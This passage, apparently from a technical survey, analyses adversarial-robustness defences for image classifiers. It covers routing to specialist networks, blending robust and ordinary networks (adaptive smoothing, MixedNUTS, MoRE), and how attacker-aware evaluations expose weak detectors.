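Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 1,000 are attacked, and uses the CIFAR-10 verifier as its specialist. The original model classifies 93.4% of clean images correctly and the verifier 85.7%, so each clean image sent to the wrong network adds 0.077 errors on average. Assume that the original model gets every attacked image wrong and the verifier gets half of them right. With the hit rates for PGD, routing has these effects:

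| False-alarm rate | Clean images sent to the specialist | Attacked images sent to the specialist | Errors added | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 388 | about 3,850 | about 190 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 215 | about 770 | about 110 |

At a false-alarm rate of either 1% or 5%, the service makes more mistakes with the router than without it. At the 5% rate, fewer than 1% of the images that reach the specialist are attacked. Routing would reduce total errors only if attacks made up more than about 1.9% of all images at the 5% rate, or 0.7% at the 1% rate. These estimates are rough, because clean images that trigger false alarms are probably harder than average, and the original model may have been wrong about many of them anyway.

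Counting all errors equally may also be wrong, because a successful attack on a content filter can do far more harm than an ordinary misclassification. In this example, the stricter threshold is worthwhile if a successful attack does at least seven times as much harm as an ordinary error. Moving from 1% to 5% false alarms avoids about 86 more successful attacks but adds about 3,080 ordinary errors, which is worthwhile only if an attack does at least about 36 times as much harm.

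A developer can work out the threshold directly. Let G be the accuracy that routing gains on an attacked image, and C the accuracy that it loses on a clean one. If errors cost the same, the router should choose the specialist when the probability of an attack exceeds

C / (G + C)

With G = 0.5 and C = 0.077, the threshold is about 13%. The specialist that Rando and colleagues trained misclassifies almost every clean image, which makes C about 0.97. G is close to 1 on the attack the specialist was trained on, so their threshold of 50% is about right for that attack.

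The detector's output may not be the probability that this rule needs. A detector trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images learns to treat attacks as common. If its output is s and the true share of attacks is p, the corrected probability is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

With p = 0.001, a detector output of 97% gives a corrected probability of only 3%. The output would have to be at least 99.4% to reach the 13% threshold. The correction also assumes that the attacks resemble those in training, and an attacker who knows about the detector can make sure that they don't.

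### Disagreement between two networks

The second rule compares the labels that an ordinary network and a robust one give the same image. On a clean image, the labels usually match. An attack on the ordinary network should change its label but not the robust network's, so disagreement suggests an attack.

The simplest routing rule based on disagreement uses the ordinary network when the two networks give the same label and the robust network when they differ. This always returns the robust network's label, because the ordinary network is used only when its label is the same. The ordinary network could therefore be removed without changing any output. Disagreement can be useful if the system instead rejects the image, sends it to a third network, or considers how strongly the two networks disagree.

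Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier*, detect attacks by how strongly two CIFAR-10 networks disagree. They join the ten logits from each network and train a detector on these 20 numbers, using 8,000 clean images and 8,000 attacked ones. They trained the robust network on images whose pixels they had shuffled within small blocks using a secret key, and did not use adversarial training.

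The table shows the accuracy of the two networks and of the detector. Detection accuracy is measured on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would score 50%. The JSMA attack changes a few pixels by a large amount.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Robust network | Detector trained on the same attack | Detector trained only on C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 91.6% | – | – |
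| FGSM | 55.7% | 81.2% | 74.0% | 55.3% |
| PGD | 10.0% | 88.2% | 99.9% | 96.1% |
| C&W | 10.0% | 91.1% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| JSMA | 10.4% | 74.3% | 94.2% | 94.0% |

Most of the errors behind the low FGSM score in the first detector column may be harmless. FGSM failed to fool the ordinary network on 55.7% of the images, and the two networks probably agree on those. A detector that flagged only the 44.3% of FGSM images that did fool the network, and no clean ones, would score (100 + 44.3) / 2, or 72.2%, which is close to the measured 74.0%. For routing, a detector should be judged on the images that the ordinary network gets wrong, since that network classifies the others correctly even if the detector misses them.

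The detector trained only on C&W misses most FGSM images. Its score of 93.9% on C&W implies a false-alarm rate of at most 12.2%. Given that rate, its 55.3% on FGSM means it flagged at most 22.8% of FGSM images, about half as many as fooled the network. It transferred well to PGD and JSMA. Osakabe and colleagues do not report an attack designed to fool both the detector and the network, and the robust network's high accuracy may depend on the attacker not having the key.

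This approach raises false alarms when the two networks disagree on a clean image. With accuracies of 95.2% and 91.6%, they must disagree on at least 3.6% of clean images, the difference between their accuracies, and could disagree on up to 13.2%, the sum of their error rates. A less accurate robust network would produce more false alarms, and adversarially trained networks often have clean accuracies in the low eighties on CIFAR-10. The approach also misses attacks that transfer to both networks, because the networks then agree on the wrong label.

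The class specialists described earlier also rely on disagreement. *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* argues that when their votes do not agree on one class, the confidence can be at most slightly above 0.5, and it sets the rejection threshold at 0.5. An attacker has to fool every specialist responsible for the class to get past this threshold, because even one correct answer lowers the confidence.

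### Classifying the type of attack

A developer with several specialists needs a router that distinguishes between attacks. *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a two-stage system called PROTECTOR. A classifier first predicts the type of change, such as l1, Euclidean or maximum-norm. The system has one adversarially trained network for each type, and the network for the predicted type gives the final answer. If the classifier's only categories are types of attack, clean images also go to a specialist, so this design doesn't by itself preserve the clean accuracy of an ordinary network.

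On a toy task, Maini and colleagues prove that different types of attack produce different distributions of images, which allows a classifier to tell them apart. They also prove that the attacker faces a trade-off, because a change that fools the first stage is less effective against the network it then selects.

A variant of the earlier artificial task illustrates both claims. It has one strong feature, equal to the correct label 95% of the time, and 90,000 weak ones. The average of the weak features, w, is close to 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1. One specialist uses only the strong feature and resists maximum-norm attacks, while the other uses the sign of w and resists l1 attacks.

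The l1 attacker has a budget of 2, which is enough to flip the strong feature but has almost no effect on w. The maximum-norm attacker has a budget of 0.045. For an input from class +1, it can move w from 0.03 to −0.015 but cannot flip the strong feature. The size of w therefore indicates the type of attack, because it stays near 0.03 under the l1 attack and falls to about 0.015 under the maximum-norm attack.

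The router can use a cut-off of 0.0225, halfway between the two values. It chooses the weak-feature specialist if w is further from zero than this, and the strong-feature specialist otherwise. The system is about 99% accurate under the l1 attack and 94% under the maximum-norm attack, whereas each specialist alone would score close to 0% on the attack it doesn't resist.

The maximum-norm attacker faces the trade-off when trying to reach the weak-feature specialist, which is the easier one to fool. To reach it, the attacker must keep w above 0.0225 or push it below −0.0225. In the first case the specialist answers correctly, and the second requires a shift of 0.0525, which exceeds the attacker's budget.

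The protection disappears when the attacker's budget rises slightly, to 0.06. The attacker can then move w to −0.03, which makes the input look just like one from class −1 after an l1 attack. The router almost always chooses the weak-feature specialist, and accuracy under the maximum-norm attack falls from 94% to about 1%. Average accuracy over the two attacks is then 50%, which matches the limit that the earlier theorem sets for every classifier on this kind of task. The trade-off therefore depends on the task and the budget, and a developer has to measure whether it holds for real images.

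Maini and colleagues support their argument with experiments on several norm-bounded attacks and common image corruptions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR outperformed earlier defences based on adversarial training by over 5% under the union of l1, Euclidean and maximum-norm attacks. They also report large gains on a wider set of attacks that included colour changes and spatial changes such as rotations.

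Those comparisons were with the single networks of the time. Jiang and Singh later fine-tuned one network with RAMP and reached a union accuracy of up to 53.5% on CIFAR-10.

Xu and colleagues' results showed that accuracy falls much less when a router confuses two norms than when it confuses a norm-bounded attack with fog. Some inputs have no single correct type, because a small enough change satisfies the l1, Euclidean and maximum-norm budgets at once.

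Collecting enough examples of each type can also be difficult, especially for new attacks. Moayeri and Feizi (2021), in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks*, reduce the number needed by training only a linear classifier on the features of a frozen encoder. The self-supervised encoder, SimCLR, learns without labels to give similar features to differently altered copies of the same image. With five pairs of clean and attacked SVHN images for training, the linear classifier detected maximum-norm PGD with over 85% accuracy. On ImageNet, with 25 examples of each type, it sorted images into eight attack types with over 40% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

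A router that identifies the right attack type 40% of the time would be wrong about the type for most attacked images. It could still send more than 40% of them to the right specialist, because several of the eight types use the same norm. If there is one specialist per norm, an image attacked with Euclidean PGD reaches the right specialist even when the router mistakes the attack for Euclidean C&W. A useful measurement would therefore group the types by specialist before counting errors.

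### Choosing the most confident network

The last rule needs no separate classifier. Every network processes the image, and the system returns the most confident network's answer. It can therefore return a correct answer even if only one network gives it, whereas a majority vote would discard that answer.

Choosing the most confident network is risky because attacks often make a network very confident in the wrong class. In the earlier example with three networks, the first gave a wrong class a probability of 0.90, while the third gave the correct class only 0.70, so choosing the highest confidence gives the wrong answer. An attacker can also deliberately aim for high confidence. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a detector that treats low confidence as a sign of attack, and attacks aimed at the confidence score got past it 99.4% of the time on CIFAR-10. The detector's AUC was 0.03, so the network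 was almost always more confident on attacked images than on clean ones.

*Synergy-of-Experts* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by giving each network a second output, a confidence output, that estimates how reliable its label is. This output is trained to predict the probability that the network gives to the true class. In the example, well-trained confidence outputs would be close to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.70, so the system would choose the third network.

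Training also divides the attacked images among the networks. For each image, the training loss depends mainly on the network that already handles it best, so the others can specialise in different images. This resembles the assignment rule of Deng and Mu, except that Synergy-of-Experts chooses one network at test time instead of averaging. Cui and colleagues report higher accuracy than other ensemble methods under both white-box and transfer attacks. However, the confidence estimates also come from networks, so an attacker can try to raise the estimate for a network that is wrong. The method works only to the extent that training has covered such attacks.

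*Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) combines the most-confident rule with a changing pool of networks. It makes several copies of a base model, adds random noise to the weights of each, and retrains the copies on transformed versions of the training data. Some copies are also adversarially trained. For each query, the system returns the label of the most confident copy. After a set number of queries, it replaces the whole pool with one prepared in advance.

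Replacing the pool is meant to stop attackers who refine an image through repeated queries, since what they learn about one pool may not apply to the next. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Amich and Eshete report that Morphence resisted attacks better than a single adversarially trained network and kept its accuracy on clean images. Replacing the pool gives less protection against a transfer attack, which may need only one query. All the copies descend from the same base model, so an image that fools that model may fool many of them. The router can then choose a fooled copy if that copy is more confident than the rest.

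## Is it better to blend the networks' outputs than to choose one?

Soft gating takes a weighted average of the networks' outputs, and hard routing is the special case where one network gets all the weight. Blending works better than choosing when the network that handles attacked images has high confidence in its correct answers and low confidence in its wrong ones. Adversarially trained networks tend to behave this way, and the best-tested blends depend on it.

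The table shows three images of a pelican. The original network and the specialist each give probabilities for pelican, kite and heron, in that order. The router gives the specialist a weight of 0.6, so hard routing uses the specialist's answer each time.

| Image | Original network | Specialist | Hard routing | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.40, 0.15, 0.45 | heron | 0.62, 0.10, 0.28: pelican |
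| Attacked, specialist confident | 0.08, 0.90, 0.02 | 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | pelican | 0.48, 0.45, 0.07: pelican |
| Attacked, specialist less confident | 0.08, 0.90, 0.02 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | pelican | 0.33, 0.54, 0.13: kite |

In the first row, the router misclassifies a clean image as attacked. Blending still produces the correct label, "pelican", because the original network puts it far ahead, while the specialist puts "heron" only slightly ahead. In the last row, blending causes an error because the specialist's lead for the correct label is too small to outweigh the original network's large lead for a wrong one.

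A blend can also return a class that neither network ranked first. If one network gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the other gives them 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, an equal blend gives the second class 0.45 and the other two 0.275 each.

### Probabilities or raw scores

Blending probabilities limits the damage a fooled network can do, because no probability exceeds 1, whereas raw scores (logits) have no upper limit. Suppose an attack drives the original network's scores for pelican, kite and heron to 5, 30 and 0, while the specialist's scores are 6, 2 and 0. With a weight of 0.8 on the specialist, the blended scores are 5.8, 7.6 and 0, so the answer is "kite". Blending the probabilities instead gives "pelican" about 0.78 and "kite" about 0.21.

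Another way to see the difference is to convert the blended raw scores back into probabilities. The probability of class i is then proportional to

p_original,i^(1 − w) · p_specialist,i^w

This blend multiplies the networks' probabilities, so a single network can almost rule out the correct class by giving it a probability near zero. The original network often does this on attacked inputs.

Bai and colleagues compared the two methods on three pairs of networks, and blending probabilities gave the better trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD. They also tried basing the blending weight on the size of the ordinary network's gradient, since a large gradient suggests that a small change could alter the output, but a constant weight did better. The gradient at one point reveals little about nearby points, and an attacker can look for an altered image where the gradient is small.

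After blending the networks' outputs, the defence takes the logarithm of each probability. This leaves the predicted class unchanged but turns the output back into scores, which most attack software is designed to take. If the software received probabilities instead, it would apply the conversion from scores to probabilities a second time, which can weaken the gradients and make the system look more robust than it is.

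In Divided We Fall, Meymani and Razavi-Far blend raw scores and feed the weighted sum straight into the standard classification loss. Joint training may keep the scores on similar scales, but it does not limit the scores a new attack can produce.

### Adaptive smoothing

*Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) blends the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, with a fixed weight α on the robust network and 1 − α on the ordinary one. Adaptive smoothing extends this by letting α depend on the image.

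The method works because of how confident each network is when it is right and when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between a network's two highest probabilities. The table gives average gaps for two small CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network and images | Accuracy | Gap when right | Gap when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean | 95.28% | 0.982 | 0.698 |
| Ordinary, AutoAttack | 0.00% | – | 0.986 |
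| Robust, clean | 83.53% | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| Robust, AutoAttack | 40.75% | 0.774 | 0.553 |

When the robust network misclassifies a clean image, its gap is usually small, so the ordinary network can correct it even with less than half the weight. The gap is usually large enough to outweigh the ordinary network's almost certain but wrong prediction when the robust network classifies an attacked image correctly.

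### How large a lead guarantees the answer

Bai and colleagues prove how large the robust network's lead has to be at a fixed α. Take the robust network's top class and any other class. The top class's lead in the blend is

(1 − α) · (its lead in the ordinary network) + α · (its lead in the robust network)

The worst the ordinary network can do is give the top class a probability of 0 and the other class a probability of 1, which is a lead of −1. The blend therefore keeps the robust network's label whenever the robust network's lead m satisfies

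m ≥ (1 − α) / α

The required lead is 0.67 at α = 0.6, 0.25 at α = 0.8 and 0.11 at α = 0.9. Below α = 0.5 it exceeds 1, so no lead can guarantee that the blend is right. In the second row of the pelican table, the specialist's lead of 0.60 is less than the required 0.67. The blend is still right because the original network's lead for "kite" is 0.82, which is smaller than the worst case the guarantee assumes.

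To certify an image, a developer must prove that the robust network keeps this lead under every change within the budget. One way is to bound how fast its probabilities can change. If L is the most that any class's probability can change per unit of distance, and m is the lead on the unaltered image, the blend keeps the robust network's label for every change no larger than

r = [ m − (1 − α) / α ] / 2L

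Randomized smoothing provides such a bound by averaging a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, L is about 1.6 in the Euclidean norm. An image with a lead of 0.9 then has a certified radius of 0.28 for the robust network alone and 0.20 for a blend with α = 0.8. The certificate covers the robust network's label, even if that label is wrong. It also holds when the weight varies with the image, if the developer sets a minimum for α and uses that minimum in the formula.

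For most adversarially trained networks, researchers can estimate the lead only by attacking the network. In the robust CIFAR-10 network, the median lead on correctly classified attacked images was 0.933, so a weight of about 0.52 should preserve half of those answers. This roughly matches the measurements, in which the blend's accuracy under PGD on the whole system rose quickly near α = 0.5, from almost zero to more than 30%, about two-thirds of the robust network's own accuracy.

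### Training the mixing network

An ideal router would set α to 0 whenever the ordinary network is right and to 1 otherwise, so the blend would be right whenever either network is. Bai and colleagues prove that a function of the image can do this if no altered image lies within the attack budget of two images from different classes. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because an attacked input from one class can match an input from the other. Training may not find the function even when it exists.

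Bai and colleagues approximate it with a mixing network, a modified ResNet-18 that reads intermediate features from both networks, which stay frozen, and outputs α. The design comes from an earlier detector. Carlini and Wagner had defeated that detector by attacking it and the classifier together, so Bai and colleagues added the second network's features and trained on stronger attacks.

Training on the blend's classification errors alone would teach the mixing network to trust the robust network too much. One robust CIFAR-10 network classified 93.01% of PGD images correctly in the training set but only 45.55% in the test set. On training images, it looks reliable even when the attack targets it directly. The mixing network therefore also learns from labels that state which of the two networks should have more weight. Let B be its error on these labels and C the blend's classification loss.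 The combination that worked best in their tests was

1.5 · B + 0.2 · B · C

The second term puts more emphasis on images that the blend gets wrong.

The training attacks vary in size and number of steps. They also include a randomly weighted term that lowers α, which shifts weight to the ordinary network. The table shows how much the choice of training attack matters on CIFAR-100. The robust network in this test scores 69.17% on clean images and 36.98% under AutoAttack.

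| Attack used in training | Clean | PGD that ignores the mixing network | PGD on the whole system | AutoAttack on the whole system | AutoAttack that also lowers α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD that ignores the mixing network | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| PGD on the whole system | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| AutoAttack on the whole system | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

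A mixing network can overfit to its training attack, just as a specialist can. The first system does well against the attack it trained on, but under AutoAttack it falls 13 points below the robust network alone. Training on two of AutoAttack's four attack methods narrows this gap to 4 points but lowers clean accuracy by about 3 points. The 4-point result therefore includes some attacks that the mixing network had not seen.

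Setting the blending weight separately for each input improves only modestly on using a constant weight. Bai and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, with both adjusted to 90% clean accuracy. Under PGD attack, accuracy was 52.6% with the constant weight and 55.1% with a mixing network that set the weight for each input, or up to 55.7% after they rescaled the network's output.

In their strongest systems, Bai and colleagues let the mixing network make only small adjustments to α, the robust network's weight. α stays between 0.96 and 1 on CIFAR-10, and between 0.84 and 0.99 or 0.815 and 0.915 in the two CIFAR-100 systems. The robust network therefore always has most of the weight, and the ordinary network changes the answer only when the robust network's lead is small.

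The best blended system on CIFAR-100 has an accuracy of 85.21% on clean images and 38.72% under AutoAttack with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. Its ordinary network alone scores 91.38% and 0.00%, and its robust network alone scores 75.22% and 42.67%. Compared with the robust network, the blend gains about 10 points on clean images and loses about 4 under attack. If all errors are equally harmful, the blend makes the fewest when attacks make up between about 14% and 72% of the inputs. Below that range the ordinary network makes fewer errors, and above it the robust network does. For a service that receives few attacks, the blend is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake.

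### MixedNUTS

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mixing network with a fixed weight and a formula that exaggerates differences in the robust network's confidence, so it trains no new network. It also discards the ordinary network's confidence by giving that network's top class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. That confidence is misleading because the ordinary network is often more certain of its mistakes under attack than of its correct answers on clean images.

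The robust network's scores go through four steps:

1. Shift and scale the scores so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Add a constant c, which is negative in practice, and apply GELU, a smooth function that pushes negative values close to 0 and leaves large positive values almost unchanged.
3. Raise the size of each result to the power p and keep its sign.
4. Multiply by s and convert the scores into probabilities.

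On CIFAR-100 the chosen values were c = −2.14, p = 3.57, s = 0.612 and α = 0.986. Suppose the robust network's top two scores after the first step are 4 and 2. The remaining steps turn them into a lead of about 0.60, if the other 98 classes end up near zero. Top scores of 3.2 and 3.0 become a lead of only about 0.004. With α = 0.986, the robust network needs a lead of 0.014 to guarantee that its top class is the final prediction, so it determines the result in the first case, but the ordinary network can change it in the second.

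Although MixedNUTS uses a blending formula, its answer is always the top class of one of the two networks. Suppose the robust network's top class is y and the ordinary network's is k. The blend returns k if

p_robust,y − p_robust,k < (1 − α) / α

and y otherwise. No third class can win, because the ordinary network gives it nothing and the robust network ranks it below y. MixedNUTS therefore works as a hard router that uses the robust network's confidence as its detector. This suggests that the benefit of these blends comes mainly from using that confidence to settle disagreements, and that averaging as such matters less.

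To choose the parameters, Bai and colleagues attack the robust network once on a small set of images and then try 512 combinations of c, p and s. For each combination they set α so that the robust network keeps the required lead on 98.5% of the attacked images it classifies correctly (99% on ImageNet). They then pick the combination that leaves the fewest clean images on which the robust network is wrong but still has the required lead. The search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop, and attacking 1,000 CIFAR-100 images takes about an hour on one graphics card. The search doesn't use the ordinary network, so a developer can replace that network later without repeating the search.

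Giving one class a probability of 1 also blocks gradients, which could make a standard attack fail even if the system is not robust. Bai and colleagues therefore built a smooth copy of the system and used its gradients to guide AutoAttack against the real one, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 41.80%. When they kept the smooth copy but made the gradients pass through all the steps above, accuracy was 42.97%. The gradient-free Square Attack then found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient-based attacks had missed.

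The table compares MixedNUTS with the networks it combines. Each ordinary network scores 0% under AutoAttack.

| Data | Ordinary, clean | Robust, clean | MixedNUTS, clean | Robust, AutoAttack | MixedNUTS, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% | 93.27% | 95.19% | 71.07% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% | 75.22% | 83.08% | 42.67% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% | 78.92% | 81.48% | 59.56% | 58.50% |

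The gain is largest on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary network's clean accuracy is furthest above the robust network's. The CIFAR-100 system uses the same two networks as adaptive smoothing, but it is 2 points less accurate on clean images and 3 points more accurate under attack.

That difference may come from how each system balances clean accuracy against robustness, rather than from a better method. When Bai and colleagues chose the MixedNUTS parameters from only 100 images, MixedNUTS scored 85.1% on clean images and 39.5% under AutoAttack, close to adaptive smoothing on both measures. The test was small, but it provides no evidence that the trained mixing network does better than a fixed weight and three well-chosen parameters.

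Both methods use a robust network that trained against attacks on itself. A specialist that trained only on stored attack samples may lack the confidence pattern that both methods need. It could be confidently wrong under a direct attack, as the original network is, and also on clean images. The specialist from Rando and colleagues misclassified more than 99% of clean images, and the original network could correct such mistakes in a blend only if the specialist's confidence margins were small. A developer can check this before building a blend by measuring the specialist's margins when it is right and when it is wrong.

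### MoRE: one gate for several attack families

Xu and colleagues' system, MoRE, blends the outputs of an ordinary network and their Euclidean and maximum-norm specialists. A larger version adds the fog and snow specialists. A ResNet-18 gate takes the image as input and gives each network a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Each training step attacks the whole system with PGD, alternating between kinds of attack, and then updates the gate and the last layer of every network together. Attacking the whole system keeps the gate from learning to mask the gradients that attacks on the individual networks use. The earlier layers stay frozen, which makes training fast and preserves most of what each specialist has learned.

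The table compares MoRE with single networks trained on several norms using the "max", "avg" and MSD methods. The first column of results gives the highest score any of the separately trained networks reached in each test. The budgets are 1.0 in the Euclidean norm and 8/255 in the maximum norm.

| Test images | Best separate network | "Max" | "Avg" | MSD | MoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.25% | 69.96% | 71.87% | 76.21% | 81.75% |
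| PGD, Euclidean | 47.97% | 44.13% | 43.21% | 43.92% | 48.75% |
| PGD, maximum norm | 48.01% | 42.43% | 40.30% | 42.83% | 41.95% |
| DeepFool, Euclidean | 56.40% | 50.80% | 49.50% | 51.20% | 52.50% |
| DeepFool, maximum norm | 54.80% | 49.50% | 49.00% | 50.20% | 50.60% |
| RayS, Euclidean | 54.40% | 51.67% | 54.50% | 44.73% | 59.50% |
| RayS, maximum norm | 46.50% | 43.40% | 43.21% | 41.11% | 46.20% |

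MoRE beats the three multi-norm networks in every test except maximum-norm PGD, where "max" and MSD score slightly higher. The comparison may overstate MoRE's advantage, because those three networks have unusually low accuracy on clean images. Networks trained by the same three methods scored between 80% and 85% on clean images in Jiang and Singh's later comparison, which used a smaller Euclidean budget.

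MoRE scores below the best separate network in five of the seven tests. Under maximum-norm PGD, it scores 6 points lower than the maximum-norm specialist. Its advantage is that it handles both norms reasonably well, but that advantage is small. MoRE scores at least 41.95% on both PGD tests, while the Euclidean specialist alone scores at least 39.29%.

The largest shortfall is on clean images. MoRE contains an ordinary network that classifies 95.25% of them correctly, but the blend gets only 81.75% right, about the same as the maximum-norm specialist. The gate probably learned to give the ordinary network little weight, because any weight it receives helps an attacker who targets the whole system. In this respect, MoRE does not achieve the main purpose of a second layer.

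Adding the weather specialists raised clean accuracy to 83.12% but lowered accuracy under maximum-norm DeepFool from 50.60% to 45.50%. The expanded system scored 65.21% on foggy images and 61.97% on snowy ones. It beat the "max" and "avg" networks trained on the same changes, but scored more than 20 points below the separate specialist for each kind of weather.

### Divided We Fall

In *Divided We Fall*, posted in December 2025 and revised in 2026, Meymani and Razavi-Far blend nine ResNet-18 networks and report a much better balance between clean and robust accuracy. Four of the networks are FGSM specialists, trained with a perturbation budget drawn at random from 0.01 to 0.09. Another four are PGD specialists, trained with a budget of 8/255 and a random number of steps between 10 and 50.

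After this first stage, Meymani and Razavi-Far train all nine networks and the gate together for 100 epochs. Each batch contains clean images plus FGSM and PGD versions of them, computed against the whole system. The gate is a small network that takes the pixels directly as input. No extra loss term encourages it to use all nine networks, and Meymani and Razavi-Far don't measure how it distributes the weights.

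On CIFAR-10, the system scores 91.2% on clean images and about 64% under PGD at 8/255. An undefended ResNet-18 in the same study scores 92.35% on clean images, so the defence appears to lower clean accuracy by little more than a point. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 that Bai and colleagues used scored 83.53% on clean images and 44.17% under 20-step PGD at the same budget.

A first reason to doubt these results is that the undefended networks stayed too accurate under attack. Meymani and Razavi-Far's undefended ResNet-18 still classified 37% of images correctly under PGD, even with 100 steps and three restarts. Seven publicly available undefended networks that they tested kept between 38% and 46% accuracy in the three-restart test. An effective PGD attack should have brought all of these networks close to zero. The undefended network that Xu and colleagues tested scored 0.00% under PGD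 at the same budget, and an undefended ResNet-18 in Bai and colleagues' tests scored 0.10%.

PGD can fail against a network that isn't robust, as Bai and colleagues note. In that case too, the score reflects a failed attack and is little evidence of robustness. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 lowered the undefended ResNet-18's accuracy only from 37.72% to 36.95%, so the attack had stopped making progress while more than a third of the images were still classified correctly.

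A second warning sign comes from a single ResNet-18 that Meymani and Razavi-Far trained on PGD. It scored 41.46% under FGSM with a budget of 0.03, but 58% under PGD with a slightly larger budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). Every image that FGSM produced was also within PGD's budget, so the network's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 41.46%. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 16% of the test images, although FGSM found them with a single gradient step.

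The same reversal appears in the other defended baselines. The network trained on FGSM scored 48.37% under FGSM and 58% under PGD. For two earlier expert systems, Synergy-of-Experts and ADVMoE, the differences were about 2 points. Misleading gradients can make a many-step attack weaker than a one-step attack, but they are unlikely to explain why so many ordinary undefended networks scored high. A PGD attack that actually used a smaller budget than 8/255 would explain both the reversal and the undefended networks' high scores, though the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

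Divided We Fall doesn't show the reversal, since its accuracy fell from 74.76% under FGSM at 0.03 to 64.2% under the strongest PGD test. These figures don't prove that its true accuracy under attack is below 64%, but if PGD missed many adversarial examples for the other networks, it probably missed some here too.

Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that hidden gradients do not explain their results, because their attacks use gradients through the gate and all nine networks, and accuracy falls as the attacks get stronger. Both points are useful checks on the gate, but neither would reveal a fault in the PGD attack itself. Their "adaptive" PGD test adds little, because in practice it is ordinary PGD with 100 steps. It averages gradients over random variation in the defence, but it uses only one sample, and the system has no randomness at test time.

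On SVHN, ADVMoE scored 42.68% under PGD with 50 steps, but 8.33% in the 100-step adaptive test and 8.13% with 100 steps and three restarts, so the attack settings could matter a lot. Divided We Fall stayed near 64% in all three tests, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a similar drop under a different attack. Meymani and Razavi-Far did not run AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack.

A more convincing evaluation would first confirm that PGD reduces the undefended ResNet-18's accuracy to almost zero, and then run AutoAttack on the complete system. It would also include a version with hard routing and the same nine networks, to measure the effect of blending. Synergy-of-Experts and ADVMoE use hard routing, but they also differ from Divided We Fall in their training and number of networks, so comparing them can't show which of these differences matters.

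## What happens when the attacker knows about the router?

A routed system returns a label for every input, so from the outside it is a single classifier. It is robust on an image only if it gives the correct label for every change within the attacker's budget. This means that whichever network the router picks for an altered image must classify that image correctly. Average accuracy can't establish this, because an informed attacker needs only one change that produces a wrong label.

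Suppose an attacker can change an image only by adding a whole number from 0 to 8 to one of its values. The original model is right for changes up to 2 and wrong for larger ones. The specialist, trained on images attacked with a change of 8, is right for changes of 5 or more and wrong for smaller ones. The detector flags changes of 7 or more.

| Change | Original model | Specialist | Router picks | System's label |
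|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | wrong | original | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | original | wrong |
| 6 | wrong | right | original | wrong |
| 8 | wrong | right | specialist | right |

This system would score perfectly on clean images and on a static attack at the full budget, yet every change of size 3 to 6 fools it. At 5 and 6, the specialist would have answered correctly, but the detector classifies the image as clean and sends it to the original model, which is as fragile as before. Lowering the threshold to 5 fixes those two cases. No threshold fixes 3 and 4, where both networks are wrong, so the developer would also have to retrain the specialist.

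With hard routing, if some allowed change to an image fools every network, no router can prevent the error. If an attacker can fool the original model on nearly every image, the system's robust accuracy can hardly exceed the share of images on which the router flags every change that fools that model. Flagging 99% of altered images is a much weaker property than flagging every such change. If the detector missed each altered version of an image with an independent probability of 1%, an attacker who tried 100 versions would get at least one past it 63% of the time. An attacker who uses gradients can usually search far more efficiently.

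A blend avoids this weakness only if the robust network always keeps enough weight. Almost any attack can fool an ordinary original model, so PROTECTOR's argument that fooling the router weakens the attack on the chosen network offers little reassurance here.

### Ten detectors, tested again

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first does not know that the detector exists, so the attack is static. The second knows everything about the detector, including its weights. The third knows how the developer trained the detector but not its weights, and has to train a copy on different data and attack that.

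Even under the static attack, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, because the C&W attack was stronger than those in the original tests. All ten failed against the attacker with full knowledge. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data sets.

Three of the detectors are much like the routers in specialist systems, because they learn from attacks on an existing classifier. Grosse and colleagues retrain the classifier with an extra class for attacked images. Gong and colleagues train a separate network to sort images into clean and attacked, and Metzen and colleagues attach such a network to the classifier's inner layers. For each detector, the table shows how many static attacks it caught and the average Euclidean length of the change an informed attacker had to make to an image.

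| Detector | Data | Static C&W attacks caught | Change that fools the classifier alone | Change that also gets past the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Gong and colleagues | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |

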